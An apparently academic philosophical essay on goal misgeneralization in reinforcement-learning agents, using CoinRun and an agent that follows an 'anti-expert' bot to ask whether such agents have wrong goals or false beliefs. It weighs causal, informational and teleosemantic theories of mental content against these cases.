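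In training, the agent was often accompanied by an "expert", a bot that always visited the spheres in the correct order and disappeared at a random point in the episode. The agent received no reward specifically for following the expert, but an extra training task, predicting the expert's position relative to the agent, encouraged the network to keep track of it. DeepMind (2022) lists this tendency to attend to the expert, along with a memory and the expert's disappearances, among the things the agent needed to learn from others. The trained agent follows the expert, remembers the route and repeats it once the expert has gone.

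Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next and never disappears. The agent receives its past reward as part of its input, so each penalty is evidence that the anti-expert is leading it to the wrong spheres. Ideally, the researchers write, the agent would have followed the anti-expert to the first two spheres, noticed the penalty at the second, and then explored to find the correct order. Instead, it kept following the anti-expert and accumulating penalties.

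Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres. According to the *Goal Misgeneralization* website, the trained agent does about as well as the expert when the two are together. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, but the trained agent scored well below zero when paired with the anti-expert.

To show what a loss of skill looks like in this environment, the researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it still made its way round the obstacles and kept up with the bot, so its low score came from where it went, not from difficulty getting there.

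Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as imitating the demonstration. The results fit that description, but they also fit an agent that wants to visit the spheres in the correct order and believes that its companion knows the order, which was true throughout training. Shah and colleagues argue that it is "straightforward in principle" for the agent to realize its mistake, since it receives the penalties as input. But the agent may have interpreted the penalties differently. The expert was never wrong in training, so the agent incurred penalties in the expert's company only when it strayed from the expert's route. An agent that had learned this might take a penalty as a sign that it was following badly, and follow more closely.

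The agent may also have had no alternative to following. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that it couldn't solve the task without a bot to follow, so it might have been unable to work out the order even if it had stopped trusting the anti-expert. But this can't fully explain the score, because the agent could have avoided the penalties by standing still, which takes no skill at exploring. If it had understood that the anti-expert was wrong and had cared about the correct order, it should at least have stopped following. The result is therefore evidence that the agent didn't have both the right goal and a corrected belief. It doesn't show whether the agent had the wrong goal, or had the right goal and a false belief that survived the penalties.

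The experiments help narrow down what the wrong goal would be. If the agent only wanted to be near its companion, it would have no reason to retrace the route after the companion had left. But the developers found that it does retrace the route, whether the route was right or wrong. This fits a goal of imitating what it has seen. It fits equally well a goal of visiting the spheres in the correct order, combined with a memory that records the companion's route as the correct order. Like Millikan's hen call, which both describes and directs, a single stored route could serve both as a record of the order and as a plan for where to go next.

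Looking inside the network hasn't yet settled whether the agent has a wrong goal or a false belief. DeepMind reports finding neurons that encode "social information and goal states", but the "goals" in this research are the spheres, and a neuron can respond to a sphere without representing it as something the agent wants.

A next step would be to train the agent with companions of varying reliability, so that it learned what a penalty indicates about a companion. If it then abandoned the anti-expert, we would know that an agent of this type can use the evidence. But the extra training might have changed the agent's goal as well as its beliefs, so we still wouldn't know whether the original agent followed the anti-expert because of a wrong goal or a false belief.

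### A wrong goal with correct beliefs

Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent could behave like this without any false belief. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which things affect which. The graph includes the agent's decisions and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that the agent tries to maximize. A second diagram represents what the agent believes about the environment.

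The proof compares two utility functions. One of them, U, is the training objective, and the other, Ũ, is an alternative. The training environment is ambiguous between the two if they have the same set of optimal policies in every training distribution σ:

argmax_π E_σ[U | π] = argmax_π E_σ[Ũ | π]

Here E_σ[U | π] is the expected utility U of policy π under σ. This condition is stricter than that of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which only required every policy that was best for the proxy to be best for the intended goal too. The proof also requires at least one distribution outside training in which every policy that is best by Ũ is very bad by U.

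The forked level meets both conditions if U gives 10 for the coin and Ũ gives 10 for the right-hand end:

| Action | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | U = 10, Ũ = 10 | U = 0, Ũ = 10 |
| Go to the ledge | U = 0, Ũ = 0 | U = 10, Ũ = 0 |

An agent could have a correct model of the world and choose optimally by Ũ in every possible distribution. It would differ from the agent the designers wanted only in its utility function. In training, whatever is optimal by Ũ is also optimal by U, so this agent would perform perfectly. A training method that might produce any agent that performs perfectly in training might therefore produce this one. When the coin is on the ledge, the agent would know this and go right, which is very bad by U. It would therefore meet the definition of goal misgeneralization even though it has no false beliefs.

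This shows that goal misgeneralization doesn't require a false belief, and that correct feedback in training can't rule out the accurate-pursuit reading. But it proves only that such an agent is possible. The proof assumes that training doesn't favor any perfectly performing agent over another, whereas agents trained with real methods tend to learn some patterns sooner than others. Real training might therefore produce this agent almost always or almost never.

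The framework also assumes much of what is in dispute about the coin agent. Every agent in it has a model of the world and a utility function, and chooses optimally according to both, so belief and goal are separate from the start. Friedl and colleagues further assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. They say they want to avoid contentious claims about AI minds, and these simplifications are reasonable for their purposes. But a proof that starts from these assumptions can't show that any actual network has beliefs and goals of this kind.

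Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved, roughly, that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every change to its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of it. Friedl and colleagues also use this theorem, but it doesn't establish that the coin agent's beliefs are accurate and its goal is to blame, even if the agent is still competent in the altered levels. The theorem applies only if the best policy varies with the circumstances. In the forked level, an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end should always go right, so it can do perfectly without knowing anything about where the coin is. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision affect nothing relevant apart from its utility, but in the real CoinRun, each move changes what the agent faces next.

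The definition of goal misgeneralization also covers an agent with the intended goal but a false belief. Suppose an agent has the intended utility function U but is certain that the coin is at the right-hand end, whatever appears on the screen. The framework allows this if the agent has to infer the coin's position from the screen instead of observing it directly. This agent goes right in every level, just like the agent with Ũ and a correct model, so it too performs perfectly in training and fails when the coin is on the ledge. The evidence-correction test can't distinguish them, because no evidence about the coin will lower this agent's p. Any difference between the two agents must lie in what makes an internal state of one of them a state about the coin.

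## Accounts of content from causes and correlations

The simplest theory of content is that a state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains the appeal of this idea with an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A photograph is of Judy rather than her identical twin Trudy because Judy played the right part in causing it. Resemblance can't explain this, since the photograph looks just as much like Trudy. A closely related idea is that a state is about whatever it carries information about, as the rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age.

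Suppose the coin agent's network contains a pattern of activity, G, that occurs when some target comes into view, and the rest of the network steers the agent towards whatever triggered G. We might then learn from G's causes whether the target is the coin or the right-hand end, but not that the agent has the target as a goal. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that believing a war has occurred is very different from having a war as a goal, even if the same concepts are active. G would belong to a goal because of how the network uses it, so the causal theory only has to determine what the target is.

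### The cow taken for a horse

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the simplest version of this idea the crude causal theory. *Covariance II*, by Robert Cummins, explains that on this theory a mental symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause the symbol to occur. If horses reliably cause a certain symbol to occur in your mind, that symbol means "horse".

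Suppose you look out of the window one night and mistake a cow for a horse. The cow caused the state, so according to the theory the state means "horse or cow at night". The animal outside fits that description, so you have made no mistake. The same reasoning turns every other apparent error into a correct representation of something broader. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, concludes that the basic causal formula "can make no sense of error".

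Cummins argues that we can't dismiss a single cow as an unreliable cause of the state, because any cause becomes reliable if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, down to the particular cow and the particular light. Some mistakes are also systematic. If someone always takes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause their "mouse" state, so the theory implies that the state is about shrews too.

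In the altered CoinRun levels, the right-hand end activates G even without the coin, and the agent runs to it. On the crude theory, a state is about whatever activates it, so G is about "the coin or the bare end" and is accurate in both cases. The theory therefore rules out the misrepresentation reading, whatever the network is like. This doesn't support the accurate-pursuit reading, because a theory on which no state could be inaccurate gives no reason to think this agent in particular got its target right.

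Fodor briefly favoured a repair that counts only causes operating under ideal conditions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with appeals to normal conditions. Even if only dogs cause a state in good light and at close range, the state might mean "dog in good light and at close range" rather than "dog". For the coin agent, the obvious choice of normal conditions is the training levels, where the coin was always at the end. G might then mean "coin at the end", which is not the intended goal either.

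### Fixing content while the agent learns

Fred Dretske proposed a different repair in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He began with a strict notion of information, on which a state M carries the information that p only if

P(p | M) = 1

This means that M never occurs unless p is true. If M's content were always information in this sense, M could never be false. Dretske therefore proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period, when conditions are good enough for the state to be a perfect indicator. A teacher might show a learner real dogs in good light until some state occurs only when there is a dog. After the lessons, a fox may cause the same state, and the learner will mistake the fox for a dog.

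This seems to suit machine learning, where training would be the learning period and the altered levels would come afterwards. If G became a perfect indicator of the coin during training, then it would be an error for G to activate at the end of a level with no coin there, as the misrepresentation reading requires. But G may have indicated something else just as perfectly during training.

Suppose there are 100 training levels, each with two places where a coin could lie, the right-hand end and a ledge. The coin is at the end in all 100 levels, and G is active at every end and at no ledge. G then has a correlation of 1 with both the coin and the end. No other measure of association can separate the two, even with more levels like these, because a place has a coin if and only if it is an end.

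Now suppose that the coin is on the ledge in 10 of the 100 levels. There are 90 ends with a coin and 10 without, and 10 ledges with a coin and 90 without. The scores now depend on what activates G in the ten changed levels:

| What activates G | Activations with a coin present | Activations at the end | Correlation with coin | Correlation with end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every end, with or without a coin | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.80 | 1 |
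| Every coin, wherever it is | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Every end and every coin | 100 of 110 | 100 of 110 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 0.80 in the top row comes from the 90 ends and 90 ledges where G and the coin agree and the 10 of each where they disagree: (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / (100 × 100). Ten levels are enough to break the tie if G follows only the end or only the coin. If G follows both, the coin and the end are tied again, but "coin or end" fits all 110 activations. This is an example of the disjunction problem, because the best-scoring description is always the one that covers everything that activated G, which leaves no errors among the cases we counted.

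An error can therefore appear only in a case that we leave out of the count, and Dretske uses the learning period to specify which cases to leave out. But in the original CoinRun training, the coin was at the end of every level that the learning period would include. His theory therefore doesn't determine whether G is about the coin, the end, the coin at the end, or either one. Running to an end with no coin involves misrepresentation if G is about the coin, but not if it is about the end.

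Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, instead measures association by how often each kind of thing causes the state when the subject encounters it. In the encyclopedia's example, one kind causes a state in four of six encounters and another in three of three. The state is about the second kind, even though the first caused it more times. This measure, too, gives the coin and the end equal scores in the original levels, and it also does so in the bottom row of the table, where both activate G every time. Rupert rules out disjunctions by restricting his theory to natural kinds, such as biological species, but neither a coin in a video game nor the end of a level is a natural kind.

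### When learning ends

Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and they may never finish learning it. An artificial agent's training ends exactly at the last adjustment to its network, but this point is still arbitrary, since the researchers chose when to stop training and could resume it. Cummins adds that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If learning requires a perfect indicator, there may never have been a learning period in Dretske's sense.

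Fodor's other objection is more damaging. Suppose the learner sees a fox just after the lessons end, and the fox causes the "dog" state. The same fox would also have caused that state if it had appeared just before the lessons ended. We might just as well say that the learner had learned to recognize dogs or foxes, and is right about this fox. Similarly, if an altered level had appeared just before the last adjustment to the coin agent's network, the bare end would presumably have activated G. G was a perfect indicator of the coin only because no such level appeared.

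A defender of Dretske could reply that the agent would have received no reward at the bare end of the level, and that training on more levels like this would eventually have changed the network. This is plausible, but it appeals to what training would have corrected rather than to what G correlated with. Philosophers who make content depend on function develop this idea. The defender can't appeal to what the teacher or the designers meant, because that would make the theory circular.

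### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which doesn't rely on a learning period, is to ask which causes of a state depend on which others. Horses cause your "horse" state, and so do cows at night, but only because they look like horses. If horses stopped causing the state, cows would stop too, but if you learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, only cows would stop causing it. Because the cows' effect on the state depends on the horses' effect, and not the reverse, the state means "horse", and you are mistaken when a cow causes it.

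More exactly, a state S means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything else causes S, its power to do so depends on Xs' power to do so, but not the reverse.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, rather than between an earlier time and a later one.

A law here can have exceptions. Hilary Putnam explains in *A Theory of Reference* that Fodor has in mind laws like those of geology, which hold other things being equal.

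For the coin agent, we would have to ask what would happen if coins no longer activated G, and what would happen if bare ends no longer did. There are four possible combinations:

| If coins stopped activating G | If bare ends stopped activating G | What G is about |
|---|---|---|
| Ends would stop too | Coins would continue | The coin, and a bare end activates G by mistake |
| Ends would continue | Coins would stop too | The right-hand end |
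| Ends would continue | Coins would continue | The coin or the end |
| Ends would stop too | Coins would stop too | Neither, according to this theory |

The last row corresponds to a standard objection to Fodor's theory. Before chemists could distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, anything that stopped one from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped the other, so the theory implies that the thought was about neither. But the top row shows that Fodor's theory, unlike the crude one, can yield the misrepresentation reading.

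In Shah and colleagues' experiment with invisible coins, the agents ran to the end without seeing a coin, but this doesn't show which row is correct. A cow can cause your "horse" state when no horses are around, yet it may do so only because horses cause that state. To apply Fodor's test, we would have to change the network so that coins no longer activate G, then check whether bare ends still do.

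Researchers can make changes like this to an artificial network, but Cummins's main criticism shows why the results might not settle the matter. Mice and shrews both produce a mousey look, which causes the "mouse" state. Cutting the connection between the look and the state stops both animals from causing the state, while cutting the connection between one animal and the look stops only that animal. To get the asymmetry that Fodor needs, we have to make the first cut when we ask what would happen if mice didn't cause the state, and the second when we ask the same about shrews.

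Suppose that coins and bare ends both activate G through a shared feature inside the network. If we cut the connection after that feature in both tests, we get the bottom row of the table, and if we cut before it in both, we get the row above. If we cut after it when testing coins and before it when testing ends, G turns out to be about the coin, and if we do the opposite, it turns out to be about the end. So we could get any of the four answers from the same network, depending on where we cut.

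One way to choose is by the smallest change to the agent. On Boghossian's interpretation of Fodor, G is about the coin if a version of the agent in which only coins activate G is closer to the actual agent than any version in which ends activate it and coins don't. But this requires a measure of closeness between networks, and counting changed connections might favour a different answer from measuring how much retraining the change would take. Putnam has a similar worry about words. The most realistic situation in which people pretending to be soldiers never prompt anyone to say "soldier" may be one in which the word means something else. Then real soldiers wouldn't prompt it either, so the dependence would run both ways.

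### Dependence now and in the past

Fodor's third condition gives different results for the coin agent depending on whether it is applied to the agent's history or, as in Fodor's version, to its present state. During training, the agent learned to go to the right-hand end because coins there earned rewards, whereas the coins would have earned rewards anywhere. Historically, then, the end's attraction depends on the coin and not the reverse, which suggests that G is about the coin and that the agent misrepresents it. But if researchers removed whatever response to coins remains in the finished network, the agent would probably still run to the end. The end's power to activate G would then not depend on the coin at present, so G couldn't be about the coin alone, and the agent wouldn't be misrepresenting it.

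Fodor considers only the present because of cases like Pavlov's experiments. A bell came to make a dog salivate only because food already did. Yet the dog's salivation isn't a thought about food, and it would be odd to call salivating at a bell a false thought.

Cummins finds the restriction ad hoc. He imagines a girl called Broomhilda, whose tribe needs mice for a potion. Mice are rare and she has never seen one, so she practises by catching shrews. Cummins thinks that the state she forms is about mice, even though only shrews have ever caused it. The coin agent's designers also wanted it to find coins anywhere, but they trained it only with coins at the end of the level. But Broomhilda knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. The coin agent has no comparable knowledge, so it is a much weaker case for content that goes beyond what the training levels contained.

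A purely historical test would also be too broad, because it would find misrepresentation whenever an agent with correct feedback learns a proxy. Such an agent always learns the proxy because it correlated with the intended goal. The crude causal theory has the opposite problem, since it never finds misrepresentation. The historical reasoning also suggests that G is about reward rather than the coin, since the coin affected training only because touching it earned a reward.

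Fodor's theory faces another objection even if we consider only the present. A coin can activate G only through the pixels that depict it. If the designers redrew the coin, it might no longer activate G, but the old picture still would. The coin's power to activate G therefore seems to depend on the picture's, which suggests that G is about a pattern of pixels. Fodor replies that people can recognize a cow from almost any glimpse or whiff, so there is no definite list of appearances that their thought could be about instead. This reply is less convincing for a game that always draws its coin the same way.

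An experimenter could also activate G by setting the network's values by hand, and this would work whether or not coins activated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for brains, where an electrode could cause almost any state independently of what the state is about. If such causes count, hardly any state meets Fodor's second condition.

The encyclopedia also reports a worry that the theory is circular. Foxes and dogs might both cause some event in the brain for purely chemical reasons. It is hard to see why foxes' power to cause it should depend on dogs' power to do so, unless the event already means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs. But then the meaning would explain the dependence, when the theory is supposed to use the dependence to explain the meaning.

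### The same problem in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study trained networks to find out what their internal states represent. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the philosopher Steve Petersen and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that most current methods inherit the disjunction problem because they rely on correlations. A researcher might look for a pattern that is active if and only if a picture contains a horse. But if the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, its real horse pattern will fail this test. The pattern may seem to have several unrelated meanings when the network is wrong about some of the pictures.

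The coin agent is an extreme case of this problem. Researchers often study what a network represents by training a probe, a small program that learns to read some fact from the network's internal activity. If they trained one probe to detect the coin and another to detect the end of the level, using only the original levels, both would learn from identical labels, because the coin is always at the end. The probes would be interchangeable, and calling one of them a coin detector would reflect only the researchers' choice of name.

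Comparing networks doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss research which found that larger models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar. They argue that this agreement can't show what any internal state represents, because it is only a pattern of correlations. They also describe later work which proved that accidental correlations become more numerous as models grow. When the researchers in that work controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared. Even a genuine similarity between two coin agents trained from different random seeds wouldn't show whether both have states about the coin or both have states about the end.

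Petersen and Wentworth suggest looking at what training optimized a pattern to do, although Wentworth isn't sure this is the right solution. A commenter on their dialogue rejected this approach and proposed judging a state by the predictions it supports. Suppose a cow at night activates your "horse" state, and you are about to shine a torch on the animal. If you confidently expect to see a horse, you are wrong. But if you think brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of what the state means. Wentworth said a related comment, which tied beliefs to expected observations, was much closer to his own view.

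This proposal allows for errors without requiring a learning period or a comparison of possible networks, and it gives researchers something to test. But if the coin agent's network falsely predicts a reward at the end of a level where there is no coin, it is wrong about the reward, like the planning agent with the false forecast, and G needn't be about the coin. To show that G is about the coin, we would need to find a prediction about the coin itself and explain why it is about the coin rather than the end of the level.

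## Accounts of content from what training selected

The coin and the right-hand end always appeared together in training, so correlations can't tell us whether G, the activity that steers the coin agent, is about the coin or the end. But only contact with the coin produced the reward. Teleosemantics can use this difference because it makes a state's content depend on its function, and on most versions that function depends on which of the state's effects explain why it exists.

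### How a function sets a standard

A heart pumps blood and makes thumping noises, but only pumping is its function. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains that this is because natural selection favoured hearts on account of earlier hearts pumping blood. Since function is defined by past selection, a thing can have a function that it can't perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. The gland falls short of a standard, but no designer set that standard, and it implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

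Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) gives the well-known example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, though poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that natural selection and learning from feedback do produce functions, because both build up complex features that reliably bring about results. Training a network is learning of this kind, since it preserves the combinations of connection strengths that have the right effects and modifies the others.

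Genetic mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network in the direction of improvement. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) think this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because both processes let us distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal. They are writing about language models that learn to predict text. The coin agent is closer to the biological case, because it tried moves and learned to repeat those that led to reward.

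### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to illustrate the distinction that teleosemantics needs here. In Artiga's description, the toy is a cylinder divided by two perforated layers, with larger holes in the upper layer. A child puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, and shakes it. Only the small red balls reach the bottom. These balls are both red and small, but they got through because they were small. Sober would say that there was selection *of* red balls but selection *for* smallness.

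*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms with it do better on average than those without it, whatever the reason. The two can differ even when the traits involved always occur together. If every round marble in a batch is red and every red marble is round, a sieve with round holes still sorts for shape and not for colour.

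Jerry Fodor argued that nature contains no facts about which traits are selected for. He thought such facts would require either a mind that chooses or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that evolution has neither. Sober replies that "selection for" is just a causal notion, and that biologists often have excellent evidence about the causes, as when agricultural pests become resistant to DDT. Fodor conceded that the mechanism of a sorting toy determines what it sorts for, and Sober sees no reason why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same.

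CoinRun is more like the toy than like nature, because its selection mechanism is a programmed rule that gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin. We can apply Sober's test by keeping the agent's run the same and changing one feature of the level. The run gets no reward if we remove the coin and keep the wall at the end, but it still gets 10 if we keep the coin and remove the wall so that the level continues past the coin. The reward therefore depended on the coin and not on the level ending there, even though no training level separated the two.

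### The argument for misrepresentation

We can now set out the case for the misrepresentation reading step by step:

1. A state's function is the effect that explains why natural selection or training kept it.
2. Training kept the coin agent's tendency to go to the right-hand end because going there led to the coin, and touching the coin produced the reward.
3. So the state behind this tendency has the function of getting the agent to the coin.
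4. A goal is about the effect that it has the function of producing.
5. So if that state is a goal, it is the goal of reaching the coin.
6. A state that guides action towards a goal represents the condition under which the action would achieve it.
7. G guides the agent to the right-hand end, and going there achieves the goal only if the coin is there. So G represents the coin as being there.
8. In the altered levels, the right-hand end activates G although the coin is elsewhere. So G misrepresents.

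This argument requires only that the coin, and not the end of the level, was responsible for the reward in training, even if the coin was always at the end.

The philosopher David Papineau proposed that a goal is about the effect it has the function of producing, and Millikan's account of desires is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau allows a desire to get its function from natural selection or from an individual's learning. In the case of learning, the relevant effects are the conditions that were rewarding, which for the coin agent would be contact with the coin.

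Critics object that some desires have no suitable history. John may want to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, although neither he nor any ancestor has gained anything by doing so. Papineau could answer that John builds this desire from concepts that acquired their contents in older, simpler desires. This difficulty doesn't arise for the coin agent, because training rewarded the same achievement thousands of times.

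The claim about states that guide action also comes from Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), which considers a system that responds to a state R with behaviour B and has the function of achieving some end E. R then represents whatever condition C would ensure that B achieves E. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear one kind of alarm call. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is coming, so the call means "eagle". It would still mean "eagle" if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, because false alarms waste effort and do not help the monkeys survive.

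This gives teleosemantics an answer to the disjunction problem. Only the occasions that explain why training kept G count towards its content, so the content doesn't have to cover everything that activates G. Fodor objected that a mistake a learner makes just after the lessons could have happened just before they ended. If an altered level had appeared late in training, the bare end might have activated G. But the agent would have received no reward there, so that occasion wouldn't help explain why training kept G.

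Papineau used to doubt that creatures without separate beliefs and desires have definite contents, but his 2016 account covers them. It might therefore cover the coin agent, even if nothing in the agent's network corresponds neatly to a belief or a desire. The agent does need a state that is active on some occasions and not on others. A frog can catch flies only if the air has enough oxygen, yet its "fly" signal isn't about oxygen. Interpreters of Millikan explain this by excluding from a signal's content any condition that holds whether or not the signal is present.

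That exclusion could also rule out the coin. If the agent has a permanent tendency to run right, then the coin's position at the end was a constant background condition of its success, like oxygen for the frog, and the tendency doesn't represent it. The argument works better for a state like G, which becomes active when a target comes into view. In training, the coin was always at the place that activated G and never anywhere else.

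### The coin or the reward

Going right took the agent to the end of the level, where it touched the coin. This produced the reward, which made going right more likely. Each step helped cause the next. Sober's distinction separates causes from features that merely accompany them, so it can exclude the wall behind the coin. Artiga argues that it provides no way to choose between several features that are all causes.

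Many biological traits have such chains of effects. The philosopher Karen Neander gives the example of a change in the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin that increases their oxygen uptake. This lets them reach higher ground, where richer pasture keeps them healthier, and so they leave more offspring. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects, so it is unclear which of them is its function.

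Butlin's account of how reinforcement learning gives a system goals raises the same question about reward. One of his examples is Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, the method adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state.

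Suppose three moves to the right take the agent to the coin, the third move earns 10, and γ is 0.9. All the estimates start at 0, and each adjustment removes the whole error. On the first attempt, only the estimate for the third move changes, rising to 10. On the second attempt, the estimate for the second move rises to 0.9 × 10, or 9. On the third attempt, the estimate for the first move rises to 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. The agent comes to prefer the first move because of what it leads to, even though the move itself earns nothing.

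Butlin distinguishes agents from other trained systems by whether their training is sensitive to how their outputs affect later inputs and rewards. An image classifier receives the correct label after every picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next, so its parts have functions but it has no goals. A reinforcement learner has goals because its training does have this sensitivity. It keeps them after training stops, since the same history still explains what it does.

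Butlin describes actions as outputs that training has selected for their contribution to cumulative reward. Taken literally, this means the coin agent's goal is reward, not the coin. Running past the coin would then be a failure by the agent's own standard, but every reinforcement learner would have the same goal, whatever its designers chose to reward. Butlin also says his paper isn't about representation and that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His account therefore gives a standard for the whole system's behaviour, but it doesn't show that any state in the network is about reward or the coin.

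The philosophers Goode and Griffiths raised a parallel problem for frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things that are usually flies. One might argue that the frog's signal is about flies, because evolution wouldn't have favoured snapping at dark specks that weren't flies. But by the same reasoning, evolution wouldn't have favoured catching flies if flies hadn't improved the frogs' fitness. The signal would then mean "fitness-enhancing thing here", and, as Artiga points out, so would every other signal in nature. If we replace fitness with reward, the same argument implies that every trained agent pursues reward.

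Goode and Griffiths concluded that the right description of what a frog detects depends on the science. Population geneticists may say that frogs detect fitness-enhancing things, ecologists that they detect flies, and neuroanatomists that they detect moving dots. Artiga replies that what a frog represents would then depend on the observer's interests, which defeats the purpose of a theory meant to explain content without appealing to anyone's mind. If so, whether the coin agent was in error would also depend on who was asking.

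Papineau has a more promising way to exclude reward, which is to define a part's specific function as the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where it appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It is also supposed to help circulate oxygen, but if oxygen doesn't circulate, the problem may be in the lungs. Similarly, a desire for water has fulfilled its specific function once the water is in the body, even if a faulty stomach prevents the water from doing any good. By this reasoning, the coin agent's goal has fulfilled its specific function once the agent touches the coin, even if a bug prevents the program from giving the reward.

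However, the same reasoning could apply one step earlier. Perhaps the goal has done its job once the agent reaches the right-hand end, and whoever built the level is to blame if there is no coin. A defender of the coin might reply that the stomach is another part of the body with its own job, whereas no other part of the agent has the job of supplying coins. But no other part of the agent has the job of supplying rewards either, so this reply would make reward a candidate again. Papineau's rule can exclude reward or the right-hand end, but it is hard to see how it can exclude both and leave only the coin.

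We might instead ask what training would have produced if the coin had been elsewhere. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained with coins in varied places learned to collect them, which might suggest that training was selecting for the coin all along. Artiga criticizes this kind of argument about frogs. If flies had lacked the proteins that nourish frogs, frogs might have evolved to catch other animals that contained them. Or, if those animals were too fast or too poisonous, frogs might have kept catching flies and adapted to different proteins. Such facts about other animals seem irrelevant to what a frog's signal is about now. Similarly, what agents learn from scattered coins depends partly on how easy the coins are to see, but making those coins fainter wouldn't change what the original agent's goal was about.

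### Two identical training runs

An invented example shows a more surprising consequence of theories based on history. Suppose that researchers train two agents with the same program, levels and random seed, which fixes every random choice the program makes. One agent gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin, and the other gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cell where the coin always lies. The coin appears on the screen in both runs, and an agent touches it at the exact moment of entering the cell.

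Let w_k be the network's settings after k updates, ξ_k the random numbers used in the next round, and r_k the rewards earned in that round. Each update has the form

w_{k+1} = U(w_k, ξ_k, r_k)

where U is the training method. The two networks start with the same settings and use the same random numbers, so in the first round they see the same screens and make the same moves. Both reward rules pay at the same moments, so the first update is the same. The second round then begins from identical settings, and the reasoning repeats until training ends. The two final networks are identical in every number.

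The researchers then put both agents in a level where the coin is on a ledge, and both run to the right-hand end. According to the argument for misrepresentation, the agent rewarded for touching the coin has made a mistake, because its goal has the function of getting it to the coin, while the agent rewarded for arriving at the cell has not, because its goal has the function of getting it there. No examination of the networks or their behaviour could show which agent was which.

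*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) tells a story about a bank's credit-scoring program. The bank explains that the same network could have become a program for evaluating political affiliation if it had been trained on different data. In that story, different training leaves the network with different settings. The two coin runs have different training histories but leave the same settings, so we can't think of the network as storing a record of what its goal is about.

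Defenders of teleosemantics can accept this result, though some will take it as a refutation. Content is supposed to explain what an agent does, so a difference in content that could never affect the finished agents' behavior seems to explain nothing. But *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) bases a thing's function on its history rather than its present dispositions. Similarly, two shopping cards can have the same word on them even though only one is a miscopied record of what a household wanted. The two agents' histories also explain their running right differently, since one came to do so through the effects of touching coins and the other through the effects of reaching a cell.

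The cards are a weaker comparison than they first appear, though. The shopper who miscopied the list would correct his card if he learned of the mistake, while the man who likes margarine wouldn't. The finished agents, by contrast, would respond identically to anything we showed them. They would diverge only if training resumed in the altered levels, and only because the reward rules outside the agents differ.

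The consequence is stranger if the rule changes during training. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings that selection had favoured for flight, but they no longer have the function of flying. Some philosophers explain this by making function depend on recent selection. Suppose that halfway through a run a programmer replaces the rule about touching the coin with the rule about arriving at the cell. The replacement doesn't change any reward or connection in the network. But if recent selection determines function, the agent's goal would at some point switch from the coin to the cell.

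### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987) also tests the claim that content depends on history. A chance collision of particles creates an exact physical replica of Davidson, and his friends and family can't tell the difference. Because natural selection and learning had no part in producing the replica, standard teleosemantic theories imply that its parts have no functions and that it has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this hard to accept.

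Suppose a faulty disk fills with random numbers that happen to match the coin agent's final settings. The resulting network would run past the coin exactly as the trained one does. On a standard teleosemantic theory, it would have no goal, so it could neither misrepresent the intended goal nor accurately pursue another. An ordinary copy of the trained agent is different because its settings come from the original, where training selected them.

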